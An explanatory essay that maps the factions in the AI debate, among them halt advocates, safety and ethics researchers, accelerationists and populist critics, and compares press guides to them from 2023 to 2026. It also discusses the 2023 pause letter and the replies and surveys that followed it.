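# Mapping the communities in the AI debate: who holds which views, and how far the labels can be trusted

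## The communities in the AI debate and the ways of sorting them

The debate about artificial intelligence (AI) concerns how fast companies should build more capable systems, which harms deserve attention first, and who gets to decide. It involves computer scientists, company executives, legislators, campaigners, philosophers and people whose work AI systems can imitate. Participants and journalists routinely sort the people involved into factions with names like "doomers", "accelerationists" or "AI ethics". Such a scheme is called a typology or, more loosely, a map. News organizations have published several since 2023. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the US broadcaster NPR, describes a range of competing voices, more than the two sides many readers would expect.

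It helps to distinguish communities from camps. Members of a community share work, meeting places, funding or friendships, but may disagree. People belong to the same camp if they share a view or a policy demand, even if they have never met.

### The groups a newcomer will meet

Halt advocates want governments to stop or ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute launched a statement calling for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that the work can proceed safely and the public strongly supports it (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The campaign group PauseAI goes further. Its *Theory of Change* calls for a worldwide halt to frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, by treaty or by pressure on the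 few companies that dominate the chip supply. Many of the group's national chapters grew out of conversations on a Discord server, according to PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*. Members also protest in person, and hundreds of people marched in London in November 2026, according to Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*. PauseAI chose its own name, and its volunteers do not necessarily dislike technology. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles one who took up biology in the hope of extending human life and still sees promise in AI.

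AI safety researchers work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists their main lines of work as alignment (making a system's goals match what people intend), control (constraining harmful behavior) and interpretability (examining how a model works inside). Sam Bowman, a researcher who wrote an early guide for newcomers, places the community on the Alignment Forum website, in private Slack groups and at informal events in Berkeley and Oxford. Kaste's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* also describes a cluster near the Berkeley campus. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts, because many of the field's opinions exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime talk at AI laboratories and coworking spaces. "AI safety"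 is the community's own name for itself, though Bowman calls the term extremely vague.

Evaluation researchers measure what AI systems can do and how they behave, using tests called "evals". *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes some tests that probe the upper limit of a model's abilities and others that check whether it will produce hate speech or instructions for making dangerous chemicals. In red-teaming, the tester plays an ill-intentioned user. Evaluation researchers want measurements that others can rely on, and they work inside AI companies, government institutes, universities and independent organizations. Many belong to the AI safety community, but the name describes a job, and it also covers someone who tests a hiring model for racial bias.

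AI ethics researchers study injustice, bias, exploitation and concentrated power in AI as companies and governments build and use it. Their main venues are the academic conferences FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (AI, ethics and society). *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) identifies a newer venue, the conference of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI, which technical safety researchers also attend. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* notes that people under the "AI ethics" label favor regulation, as safety researchers often do, but tend to think that others overstate the speed of AI progress. Some members call themselves "the FAccT community". Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* offers a less welcome name, "Bluesky AI", after the social network, for the wider left-leaning coalition that formed around them.

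Accelerationists want companies to develop AI faster and with few legal limits. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), an explainer from the news agency AFP, names the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and the former White House AI czar David Sacks among the leading figures. According to Justen, accelerationists worry that governments may use AI regulation as a means of control, that large companies may use talk of safety to burden small rivals, and that every delay means deaths that AI could have prevented. Accelerationists gather on X, formerly Twitter, where the effective accelerationism movement, or e/acc, named itself in 2022. Justen estimates that fewer people use that name now than at its peak in 2024. Much of the movement's spirit has passed to what Justen calls the "Tech Right".

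The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology", transformative in the way electricity and the internet were. They reject both utopian and catastrophic forecasts and want people to stop treating AI as a separate species or an impending superintelligence. The phrase is their own, and their April 2025 essay made it a standard point of comparison. Yet when Justen wrote, the camp had hardly any community behind it, and nobody was hosting conferences or lobbying lawmakers for the idea.

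Policy groups are think tanks, campaigns, trade bodies and political committees that try to shape AI law. Their views differ. The Future of Life Institute, which calls itself the world's oldest and largest AI think tank, campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Andreessen and his allies fund political committees that back lawmakers from both US parties who promote AI growth, and eNCA describes the AI company Anthropic as leading an effort to match that spending.

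Populist critics object to the power technology companies have over ordinary people. Justen includes Steve Bannon and Marjorie Taylor Greene, from the American right, because they are concerned about lost jobs, children's safety and threats to family and religious values. Others come from the labor and climate movements. The nonprofit Irreplaceable, whose founders include climate activists and leaders of civil rights organizations and national unions, launched in August 2026. Two months later it organized rallies across 50 US cities and college campuses. About two dozen people came to the rally outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, some with signs reading "We Didn't Elect Big Tech", according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). Observers use the label "populist" for these people, who tend to organize under the name of a cause.

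Artists, including writers, actors, musicians and illustrators, joined the debate because AI companies scraped their work without permission to train models. Many want the right to refuse this use and to be paid when they agree to it, while others use AI as a tool. They organize largely through unions and professional associations that predate the debate. The label "artists" describes only their occupation.

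### Names chosen and names imposed

"Doomer" is the clearest example of a label applied by outsiders. It usually refers to people who think advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe, and opponents use it more than the people it describes. *some reasons to not say doomer* describes how its author had assumed the word meant anyone whose p(doom), or stated probability of such a catastrophe, was above roughly 80 percent, then asked other guests at a party and found that they drew the line elsewhere. *What is an "AI doomer"?* separates people who find extinction plausible enough to justify some sacrifices from people who find it highly probable. Many heads of AI companies hold the milder view. Neither view commits a person to a particular policy, since someone can expect catastrophe and still think a ban unworkable. "Halt advocate" is therefore the better term for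 someone who wants a ban, however likely they think catastrophe is.

Critics of the safety community also coined TESCREAL, an acronym that joins seven futurist and ethical movements into one "bundle". Even the names groups choose for themselves can offend. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, observe that reserving "safety" for the risk of extinction implies that a biased policing system is not a safety issue for the people it misjudges. Reserving "ethics" for present-day harms wrongly implies that concern for people in the far future is not an ethical position.

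The meaning of "AI safety" depends heavily on the speaker, and accounts differ even on where the phrase began. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* says its older sense covered practical problems, such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* instead traces it to researchers' fear that an AI would develop hostile aims and destroy civilization. Axios reports that the phrase later came to include ethics specialists' warnings about discrimination in lending, hiring and policing, and then the "guardrails" against false or hateful output that companies added after ChatGPT appeared. It also reports that Elon Musk and his allies have since tried to make "safety" mean removing many of those guardrails, arguing that censorship is the greater danger. People who say they favor AI safety may therefore disagree about whether a chatbot should refuse racist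 requests.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose that any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI counts as AI safety, including research on bias, privacy and the use of artists' work without consent. They think many safety researchers would probably agree if asked. In practice, though, those researchers and their organizations often reserve the term for catastrophic risks from future systems. The choice of definition affects which projects get priority and which experts governments hear from. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) finds that influential international reports already use "safety" for the full spectrum of risks from advanced AI. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) objects, from a safety engineering perspective, that AI developers equate safety with a system doing what its makers intend, even though such a system can still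 hurt people. In politics, the word can also be used dismissively, as in the rhetoric against "hand-wringing about safety" quoted in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025).

### Five things a map can sort by

*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) sorts people in the AI debate by their beliefs about the future. It divides them into proponents of existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction), accelerationists and critical AI scholars, because these three groups differ most directly in how they assess risk. The study examines one foundational text from each group and presents the result as a snapshot of three dominant narratives.

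Two people who agree on the odds of catastrophe can still have different moral priorities and disagree about whose suffering comes first. Bristow and colleagues see mainly utilitarian values in alignment research, which aims to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations. In ethics research they see a concern for equality and for whoever carries the heaviest burdens. They treat this difference as independent of how likely each side thinks disaster is.

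The communities can also be sorted by occupation. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and asked for their primary research area, rather than sorting them into "safety" and "ethics", because some disciplines fit neither. In response, 32 people answered technical, 26 sociotechnical, 25 governance and 10 normative. Technical researchers placed less value on studies with human subjects and collaborated across disciplines less often. Occupation therefore predicts at least some differences in methods, though Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a single conference.

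Social and funding ties are another way to sort the communities. *Whose Safety?* (2026), written from the ethics side, borrows a description of AI safety as an "epistemic community" whose members share methods, overlapping funders and a focus on long-term and catastrophic risk. Evaluation researchers fall inside it. By Justen's count, the foundation Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has put more than $530 million into AI risk since 2016; it also funds Justen's employer. But people with common ties can be bitter opponents. Justen reports "open wounds" between the foundation's network and the circle around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity.

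The last basis for sorting people is the policy they demand. Bannon, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the actor Stephen Fry all signed the superintelligence statement, and no other basis would group them together. The signatories do not all describe the demand in the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures.

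Sorting people on these different bases can put the same person in very different communities. Dana, an invented example, tests models for dangerous abilities under contract to an AI laboratory where most of her friends work. She thinks a catastrophe is more likely than not. She is most troubled that the poorest people would suffer most from it, as they already do from today's biased systems. She opposes a moratorium because she expects less careful developers to ignore it.

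| Basis | Dana's answer | Whom the map puts her with |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about the future | Catastrophe is more likely than not | People whom opponents call doomers |
| Moral priority | The worst-off come first | AI ethics researchers |
| Occupation | Tests models | Evaluation researchers |
| Social and funding ties | Friends and income at a laboratory | AI company staff |
| Policy demand | No moratorium | Accelerationists, on this question |

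Each row is accurate, but a reader who knew only the first would probably guess her policy wrong, and one who knew only the last would probably take her for an optimist. People who map these communities often combine several bases for sorting, which makes their groups harder to interpret. Justen's "tribes", for example, must have shared beliefs, a feeling of camaraderie, and common infrastructure such as events or funders. The normal-technology view has many readers but no conferences, so it does not count as a tribe.

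### Sorting and cross-cutting views

How much we can infer from a label depends on how closely people's opinions are correlated. Sorting is the process by which separate opinions become correlated, until one of them predicts the rest. A cross-cutting view is one that doesn't fit the expected pattern, such as Dana's opposition to a moratorium.

Suppose that in a group of 100 people, 50 expect catastrophe and 50 want a halt. If the two opinions are unrelated, 25 of the people who expect catastrophe want a halt and 25 do not, so knowing someone's forecast doesn't help in guessing whether they want a halt. If 40 of the 50 who expect catastrophe want a halt, and only 10 of the other 50 do, a guess based on the forecast is right 80 times in 100. If opinions are completely sorted, the guess is always right. Sorting makes a bigger difference when there are more questions. Five yes-or-no questions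 allow 32 combinations of answers, but complete sorting leaves only two. A stranger could then infer nearly all of someone's views on those questions from the label "doomer" or "accelerationist", whereas if opinions are unsorted, the label predicts little beyond the one opinion that defines it.

Bristow and colleagues draw on political science to argue that high levels of sorting make stereotyping easier and raise the risk of destructive conflict. With less sorting, there are more "surprising validators", people who side with their usual opponents on some point and so help each group understand the other. Any majority is also more likely to include members of any given minority. Their essay does not measure whether the AI debate is highly sorted. It lists disagreements that may or may not track the divide between safety and ethics, such as whether openly released models are dangerous and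 whether the concentration of power in AI companies is antidemocratic. Bristow and colleagues maintain that many people hold combinations of views that fit neither stereotype. Justen, whose guide is built on group labels, likewise warns that knowing someone's rough affiliation is not enough to know their exact beliefs.

The San Francisco rally that KQED covered is an example of cross-cutting views. An organizer from Stop the AI Race spoke in favor of a freeze on AI development, and signs in the crowd also read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Everyone in that crowd would fall into one group if sorted by policy demand, but sorting them by belief about the future would require asking each person what they expect AI to do.

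## Press guides to the factions, 2023 to 2026

Guides to the factions in the AI debate became common in spring 2023. The Future of Life Institute had just published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. According to ITPro Today, policymakers did not seem to know how seriously to take such warnings. Asked that April whether AI was dangerous, President Biden answered, "It remains to be seen. Could be." Journalists, commentators and at least one investor have since written guides. Most of the guides describe three or four camps, but they often differ on who belongs in which.

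### The first guides

Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* appeared on March 31, 2023, while the letter was still news. Despite the title, its two reporters mainly sorted worries: killer robots, job loss, bias, privacy and national security. Unlike a list of camps, this list allows for a person who holds all five worries without contradiction, but it is less useful for understanding why a particular speaker is worried. Each reporter also wrote a separate opinion. One argued that preventing AI would mean halting technological progress, and called for public investment in research on keeping AI contained. The other wrote that the most extreme warnings came from a small group, many of them in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to help others as much as possible. This reporter added that rich donors had given the group outsized influence, while the working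 conditions of data labelers got little attention.

The Washington Post's guide, which ITPro Today reprinted on April 12, named four factions: AI safety, "AGI believers", doomers and ethicists. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means software as smart and capable as a human.) The Post described each faction's argument, backers and influence. It separated doomers from AI safety researchers even though the two share online forums and many beliefs. By the Post's definitions, safety researchers work on making AI systems obey their programmers, while doomers have concluded that a sufficiently powerful AI will wipe out human life. The guide had no category for accelerationists, whose online movement was only a few months old, or for people who see AI mainly as a contest with China.

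Rhys Lindmark, who writes a newsletter about emerging technology, responded to the same letter by dividing people into eight "tribes". Lindmark sorted builders by the layer of technology they work on and critics by when they expect the harm. Doomers worry about the long term, "alarmed globalists" about the medium term and "AI justice activists" about the present. "Progress agnostics" are not very worried, and "intelligence aligners" want to use AI to keep AI in line with human values. Unlike the other guides, Lindmark's also includes users, with a tribe of "LLM psychologists" who have become skilled at getting work out of chatbots.

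### Three-sided maps

In September 2023, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders proposed sorting the camps by vocabulary. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (Schneier on Security) describes "doomsayers" who talk about safety, "reformers" who talk about ethics or integrity, and "warriors" who talk about national security and competition. The essay treats the whole debate as a contest over power and resources. Schneier and Sanders agree with the reformers and recommend a publicly directed AI project as a counterweight to the companies.

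Their evidence about motives is uneven. They base their case against the doomsayers partly on what Musk "reportedly" believes about voting rights and what is "widely believed" about the climate views of Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded prominent AI safety centers. The warriors disagree about policy. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted regulations that start-ups would struggle to afford, while the investor Reid Hoffman wanted to accelerate AI development.

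Adam David Long defined the three sides differently that summer in *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where fear of advanced AI is common. Long's doomers fear the end of the world, "boosters" fear missing out on AI's benefits, and "realists" fear what powerful people will do with AI. Long argued that two sides unite against the third on almost every important issue. Doomers and realists both want more regulation than boosters do. Realists and boosters both consider extinction a distraction. Doomers and boosters both think AGI may be a few years away.

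Long's main example is a 2023 Munk Debate, a public debate on whether AI poses an existential threat. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does. Their opponents were the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, whose arguments Long had trouble fitting together. LeCun treated the dangers as engineering problems that people would solve. Mitchell doubted that AI could become that dangerous in the near term, and worried more about lost jobs and disinformation.

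Part of the pattern Long found is guaranteed, because if three sides answer a yes-or-no question and do not all agree, two of them must give the same answer. The claim is informative only about which two agree, and a commenter found a counterexample to that. LeCun, whom Long counts as a booster, thinks today's language models are a detour and AGI is a long way off, which puts him with the realists on that question. Another commenter pointed out that Bengio worries about both extinction and the concentration of power, and that Long had left out the heads of the leading laboratories, who call AI dangerous but are building it. Long conceded that there might be two kinds of booster, those who think catastrophe unlikely and those who expect to prevent it. When a friend asked which group Long belonged to, Long said it depended on the day.

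### Guides by people with a stake

Hoffman published his own guide in January 2025 in *Superagency*, a book written with the journalist Greg Beato. Knowledge at Wharton's *Embracing AI* reports how he explained it at the Wharton business school. He said doomers think AI is an existential threat that should be stopped, gloomers see job loss as inevitable, zoomers want full speed ahead, and bloomers drive forward "while tapping the brakes". The scheme sorts people by attitude, and its definition of a doomer combines a forecast with a policy, which leaves no obvious place for someone like Dana, the invented model tester. Arango's reading notes on the book, also titled *Superagency*, instead describe gloomers as people who think talk of extinction distracts from near-term risks such as disinformation and systemic bias. That definition puts them close to Schneier and Sanders's reformers.

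Hoffman calls himself a bloomer, but Schneier and Sanders had counted him among the warriors, and Long had counted him among the boosters. He also has a good deal of money at stake. In the introduction to *Superagency*, which Griscom published in *What Could Possibly Go Right?*, Hoffman lists his connections: early donor to OpenAI, leader of its first investment round in 2019, board member until 2023, co-founder of Inflection AI, and a director of Microsoft. He responds to the charge of self-interest by saying that he invests because he believes AI will benefit humanity. That may well be true, but it does not establish whether "bloomer" is a fair description of his position. Kirkus Reviews called the book's ideas "industry-friendly".

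Other authors also put themselves in the group that sounds most sensible. In *AI Doomer Doublethink*, Internet of Bugs divides the field into accelerationists, doomers, cheerleaders and "the Skeptics like me", and calls the skeptics' argument "pretty straightforward". This can persuade readers. Arango asks which of Hoffman's four positions feels more reasonable, then sides with the bloomers, Hoffman's own group.

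Justen's guide to the "tribes", which covers events up to December 2025, began as a talk for incoming AI journalists, so it may influence how they write about the factions. It describes AI safety, "Ethics & Bias", the accelerationists of e/acc, and two groups competing for influence in the Trump administration, the Tech Right and the MAGA base. Justen works at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism and discloses that the center's funder, Coefficient Giving, is "a major player in this story". The guide spends far more space on the history and quarrels of AI safety, which Coefficient Giving also funds, than on the ethics researchers. But it also reports that the foundation's co-founder Holden Karnofsky married a co-founder of Anthropic and later joined the company, that one of the foundation's program leads sat on Anthropic's board, and that its main donor was an early investor in the company.

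The news agency AFP wrote its guide, which eNCA published in September 2026, for readers with no background. It sorts people by how they weigh AI's dangers against its speed. It describes doomers who warn about AI, accelerationists who build it, and a cautious middle of large companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, that try to avoid being caught on the wrong side of a political fight. The guide mentions opposition to data centers across the United States but has no camp for those opponents or for AI ethics. McQue's NPR guide, from the same month, also presents more than two sides.

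### Where the guides put six people

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, and Altman runs OpenAI. Elon Musk was OpenAI's first investor and signed the 2023 letter. Geoffrey Hinton and LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Bengio. Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team until 2020 and then founded a research institute. The table shows the heading under which each guide discusses these six people, and an empty cell means the guide does not place that person. Semafor has no column because it sorted worries rather than people, and Hoffman has none because his four definitions do not assign any of the six to camps.

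| | Washington Post | Lindmark | Long | Schneier and Sanders | Justen | AFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | | | | | AI safety, disputed | Doomers |
| Altman | AGI believers | Intelligence aligners | | Warriors | | Cautious middle |
| Musk | AI safety; AGI believers | Alarmed globalists | | Doomsayers | | Doomers |
| Hinton | | | | Doomsayers | AI safety | Doomers |
| LeCun | | | Boosters | | | Accelerationists |
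| Gebru | AI ethicists | AI justice activists | Realists | Reformers | Ethics & Bias | |

The guides agree fairly well about the three researchers. They always place Hinton with the people who warn of catastrophe and LeCun with the optimists, and Gebru's five labels mostly describe one group, people concerned with harms that AI already causes. But the guides differ on whom they group with her. Long puts her among the realists with Klon Kitchen and Michael Lind, who worry about how foreign enemies, notably China, might use AI. A commenter called it a "catastrophic" mistake to put such concerns in the same category as Gebru's. Schneier and Sanders put rivalry with China in a separate camp from hers.

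The company leaders' labels vary much more from guide to guide. Altman appears under a different heading in each of four guides, and each heading reflects something he or OpenAI has done. He has spoken of AGI's great benefits, argued that some alignment techniques also make models more capable, and backed rules against misuse by criminals and terrorists. OpenAI warns of AI's dangers while speeding up AI development. Musk's labels depend heavily on donations and a signature. The debate changed between 2023 and 2026, but three of Altman's four labels date from 2023, so a large part of the disagreement must come from the guides' different sorting criteria.

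AFP puts Amodei under the same heading as Eliezer Yudkowsky. Both men warn of catastrophe, so the heading is defensible as a description of what they fear. But it is misleading about what they want governments to do, because Yudkowsky wants AI development shut down, while Amodei's proposals concern its pace. Justen instead presents Anthropic as a company that divides the AI safety community, which is more informative but too long for a headline.

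The guides also disagree about whether "AI safety" and "doomer" mean the same thing. The Post used them for different groups. Schneier and Sanders wrote of their doomsayers that "these are the A.I. safety people". Justen placed Yudkowsky within AI safety, as one side in its internal disputes. A reader who moved from one guide to another could easily mistake a difference in labels for a change in someone's opinions.

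None of the guides gives artists or evaluation researchers their own camp. Semafor describes artists as people whose work companies have taken, while Lindmark describes them as enthusiastic users who now see themselves as creative directors. A reader of Justen's guide proposed adding Catholic ethicists, citing the Vatican's guidance on AI and a public clash between the Pope and Marc Andreessen.

### What the guides are good for

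Press guides have the advantage of speed, since deriving camps from data takes longer. Semafor's guide appeared nine days after the date on the pause letter, when readers had no survey to help them interpret the letter. The 2023 guides also identified divisions that later guides still use, such as the one between people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms.

The guides are also useful for showing the factions' financial interests. The Post promised to help readers decode "financial incentives" along with ideologies, and it reported that Open Philanthropy gave Yudkowsky's nonprofit $14.8 million between 2016 and 2020. Schneier and Sanders explain how expensive safety rules could protect large AI companies from competition. AFP observes that accelerationists make their fortunes from the technology they promote. Readers of opinion articles by any of these people would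 want to know about these interests, which newspapers do not always mention.

Money is a poor way to sort people, however, because some donors fund more than one faction. Peter Thiel helped finance both DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, and Yudkowsky's nonprofit, one of its fiercest critics. He gave the nonprofit $1.6 million in its early years, according to ITPro Today, and Semafor lists him among the funders of AI safety. Justen adds that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel in 2010, and that Thiel made the first major investment in their company within weeks. By 2026 Thiel had distanced himself from the nonprofit's views, and AFP described the accelerationists as personally and philosophically aligned with him.

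Knowing who benefits from a position also doesn't show whether it is correct. Even if safety rules suit large companies and fast development suits investors, a reader still wouldn't know whether advanced AI is dangerous.

### Justen's test for a tribe

Of these writers, only Justen states what a group needs in order to count as a tribe. Its members must share beliefs, camaraderie and infrastructure, and they must see AI as something larger than a new product or the subject of their day job. A tribe in this sense is both a community and a camp. The candidates that fail this test are China hawks, academic AI researchers, and people who regard AI as a normal technology.

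Justen thinks "China hawks" fails as a label because nearly everyone in Washington says they want to "beat China" and uses the phrase to defend contradictory policies. AI safety advocates say regulation will build trust and speed adoption, while the Tech Right says the private sector should be left alone. On exports, safety advocates and traditional national security hawks want to deny China advanced chips, but the Tech Right wants to sell them widely so that the world depends on American technology. This is good evidence that the slogan is a poor guide to which policies someone supports. The group Schneier and Sanders call warriors is further evidence, since its members share a language of security and competition but disagree about whether to regulate.

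But the argument is weaker when applied to the hawks themselves. The national security hawks in Justen's example have a definite policy on chips. Justen also did not disqualify AI safety for contradictory policies, though some of its members hope Anthropic will succeed and others think it should not exist in its present form. Justen's stronger reason is that genuine China hawks are not a prominent or coherent enough AI group, but the guide offers little evidence for this.

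Justen's two reasons for the academics are that they lack a shared, passionate ideology about AI's future and that they no longer shape the most advanced systems. Companies can afford the computing power and the salaries, and 71 percent of AI PhD graduates now go into industry and 20 percent into academia, compared with a roughly equal split in 2011. But influence is not one of the four criteria, so these figures are irrelevant. The lack of a shared ideology is a better reason, and the other guides support it. Academics share an occupation, but they are spread across the camps. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, for example, have all worked in universities and disagree about whether AI could destroy humanity.

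The exclusion of the normal-technology view, for lack of conferences and lobbying, is the most questionable. It is fair if the aim is to describe communities, but the view still has a place in the debate. Justen mentions that the "AI 2027" team, which published a scenario of very rapid progress, wrote a joint piece with Narayanan and Kapoor about where they agree and disagree. Conferences and lobbying also cost money, and Open Philanthropy helped pay for the AI safety community's. The criterion therefore partly measures which ideas have attracted rich donors, and it does not show how many people hold the normal-technology view.

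## Safety and ethics researchers: the 2023 pause letter and the publication record

The open letter that prompted the first press guides also divided researchers who study the harms of AI. Some of the people most worried about losing control of AI signed it. Several of the best-known AI ethics researchers condemned it within days, although they too wanted governments to restrain AI companies. Two later studies looked for the same division in thousands of research papers. Both reported a wide gap between AI safety and AI ethics, but its size depends a good deal on the counting method.

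### The letter and its signatories

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated March 22, 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every major developer. If the companies did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that developers followed them. The signatories also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to distinguish real media from synthetic, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

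The Future of Life Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that the proposed pause would not stop all AI research or affect systems already on the market.

The signatories argue for the pause by asking four questions: whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda, whether to automate all jobs, including the fulfilling ones, whether to develop nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, and whether to risk losing control of civilization. Ethics researchers also study propaganda and job losses. The last two questions belong to the AI safety tradition.

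By March 29, more than 1,100 people had signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to Fortune (2023). Yoshua Bengio's signature gave the letter scientific weight, and his institute, Mila, announced it in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that early signatures for Yann LeCun and China's president, Xi Jinping, were fake, and that the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, then began to verify new signatories. PC Gamer also found that the Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about $4.2 million. The letter's page now shows 31,810 signatures.

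### The reply from ethics researchers

The first footnote of the letter cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied on March 31 in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, which they had proposed themselves, but they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations.

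Gebru and colleagues listed three continuing harms that they said the letter does not address: companies exploit workers and take data on a huge scale to make products that enrich a few firms; synthetic media reproduce oppression and damage the supply of reliable information; and power is concentrating in a few hands, which worsens inequality. They blamed the omission on longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions made now. They also objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds" because it directs attention to the software when responsibility belongs to the people who build it.

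They proposed regulation that would force companies to disclose their training data and model designs. They wanted the people most affected by AI to have a say, including immigrants who face automated border controls, gig workers, and artists whose work companies have taken. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, also objected that it was unclear what would count as "more powerful than GPT4", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. She added, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who later described AI as a "normal technology", published a separate reply, *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*.

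The charge that the letter addresses no ongoing harm is partly fair. The letter does not mention exploited workers or companies taking people's data, and it treats propaganda mainly as a future threat. But its signatories objected to leaving decisions to "unelected tech leaders", and Gebru and colleagues quoted that line with approval. Both groups wanted watermarks, legal responsibility for developers and less power for executives. Gebru and colleagues argued mainly against the reasons for a pause and said little about whether a six-month delay would itself do harm.

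### Why people signed

A signature on the pause letter doesn't show why the person signed it. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), emailed 143 early signatories, including the first hundred with public email addresses and nearly every early signatory from MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people.

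Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not accept the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and its justification were wrong. One signatory had not read the whole text. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed really expected a pause.

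They signed because they wanted AI development to slow down and thought a prominent letter would help. Some hoped to give companies an excuse to be cautious, and others wanted to alert regulators or the public. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

Many of the interviewees' worries also appear in the ethics researchers' reply. They talked about disinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the growing power of a few companies. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was angry that technology firms outsource content moderation to poorly paid workers and give them no psychological support for the disturbing material they see. Gebru and colleagues had included traumatized workers who filter AI output among the people who should be heard. James Koppel, a programming researcher, worried instead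 about human extinction, and thought that even a 1 percent chance of it was reason enough not to build systems more powerful than GPT-4.

This was a student project for a university course, with a small and unrepresentative sample. The institute had approached many early signatories personally, and only about a quarter of the people Struckman and Kupiec emailed contributed. The interviews therefore cannot show what share of the 31,810 signatories feared extinction. But a few clear cases are enough to show that a person could sign without believing the letter's forecast, and every interviewee approved the account of their own views. Treating the signatories as people who expect catastrophe would misclassify Vardi and probably most of the other interviewees.

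### Two stereotypes and the disagreements behind them

In their 2024 essay, Bristow and colleagues argue that the picture of two camps is a stereotype, and they capitalize "Ethics" and "Alignment" to signal that they do not endorse it. The stereotypical Ethics camp focuses on bias, inequality and mistreated workers. It traces these problems to society, dismisses recent AI progress as hype and holds developers responsible for what they build. The stereotypical Alignment camp focuses on human extinction, which it treats as a technical problem. It thinks the excitement about AI is justified and believes that competition between companies and countries limits developers' choices.

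Each group has many grievances. Ethics researchers complain that alignment researchers assign probabilities to catastrophe without evidence and make faulty comparisons with nuclear weapons. They describe the alignment community as a closed group, mostly of highly educated white men from affluent backgrounds, who mistake their own priorities for humanity's. They object to its funding, its influence on governments, and its links to the ideologies that some critics call TESCREAL. Some researchers also say they lost professional standing for raising concerns about biased algorithms, often at companies that now invest in the alignment community's concerns.

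Alignment researchers reply that their critics dismiss uncontrollable AI without a sound argument. If the danger is real, they say, working only on present harms could be pointless. They resent ridicule, such as calling language models "spicy autocorrect". They also consider accusations of a corrupt ideology unfair, because preventing a disaster is worthwhile whatever else the people trying to prevent it believe. Some of them, too, report being punished socially and professionally for speaking in good faith.

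Much of this quarrel depends on a factual disagreement. Alignment researchers generally think that continued progress will eventually produce autonomous systems that nobody can control. Ethics researchers think this is extremely unlikely in the foreseeable future, if it is possible at all. Whether someone accepts the danger determines whether they see money spent on it as prudent or as a loss to people whom AI already harms. The complaint about money also assumes that the two causes compete for a fixed budget, which is disputed.

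Bristow and colleagues notice that ethics researchers see the problems as social but expect developers to be able to do something about them, while alignment researchers see the problems as technical but doubt that developers can solve them. This is odd because social problems are usually harder to solve than technical ones, which should be within developers' reach.

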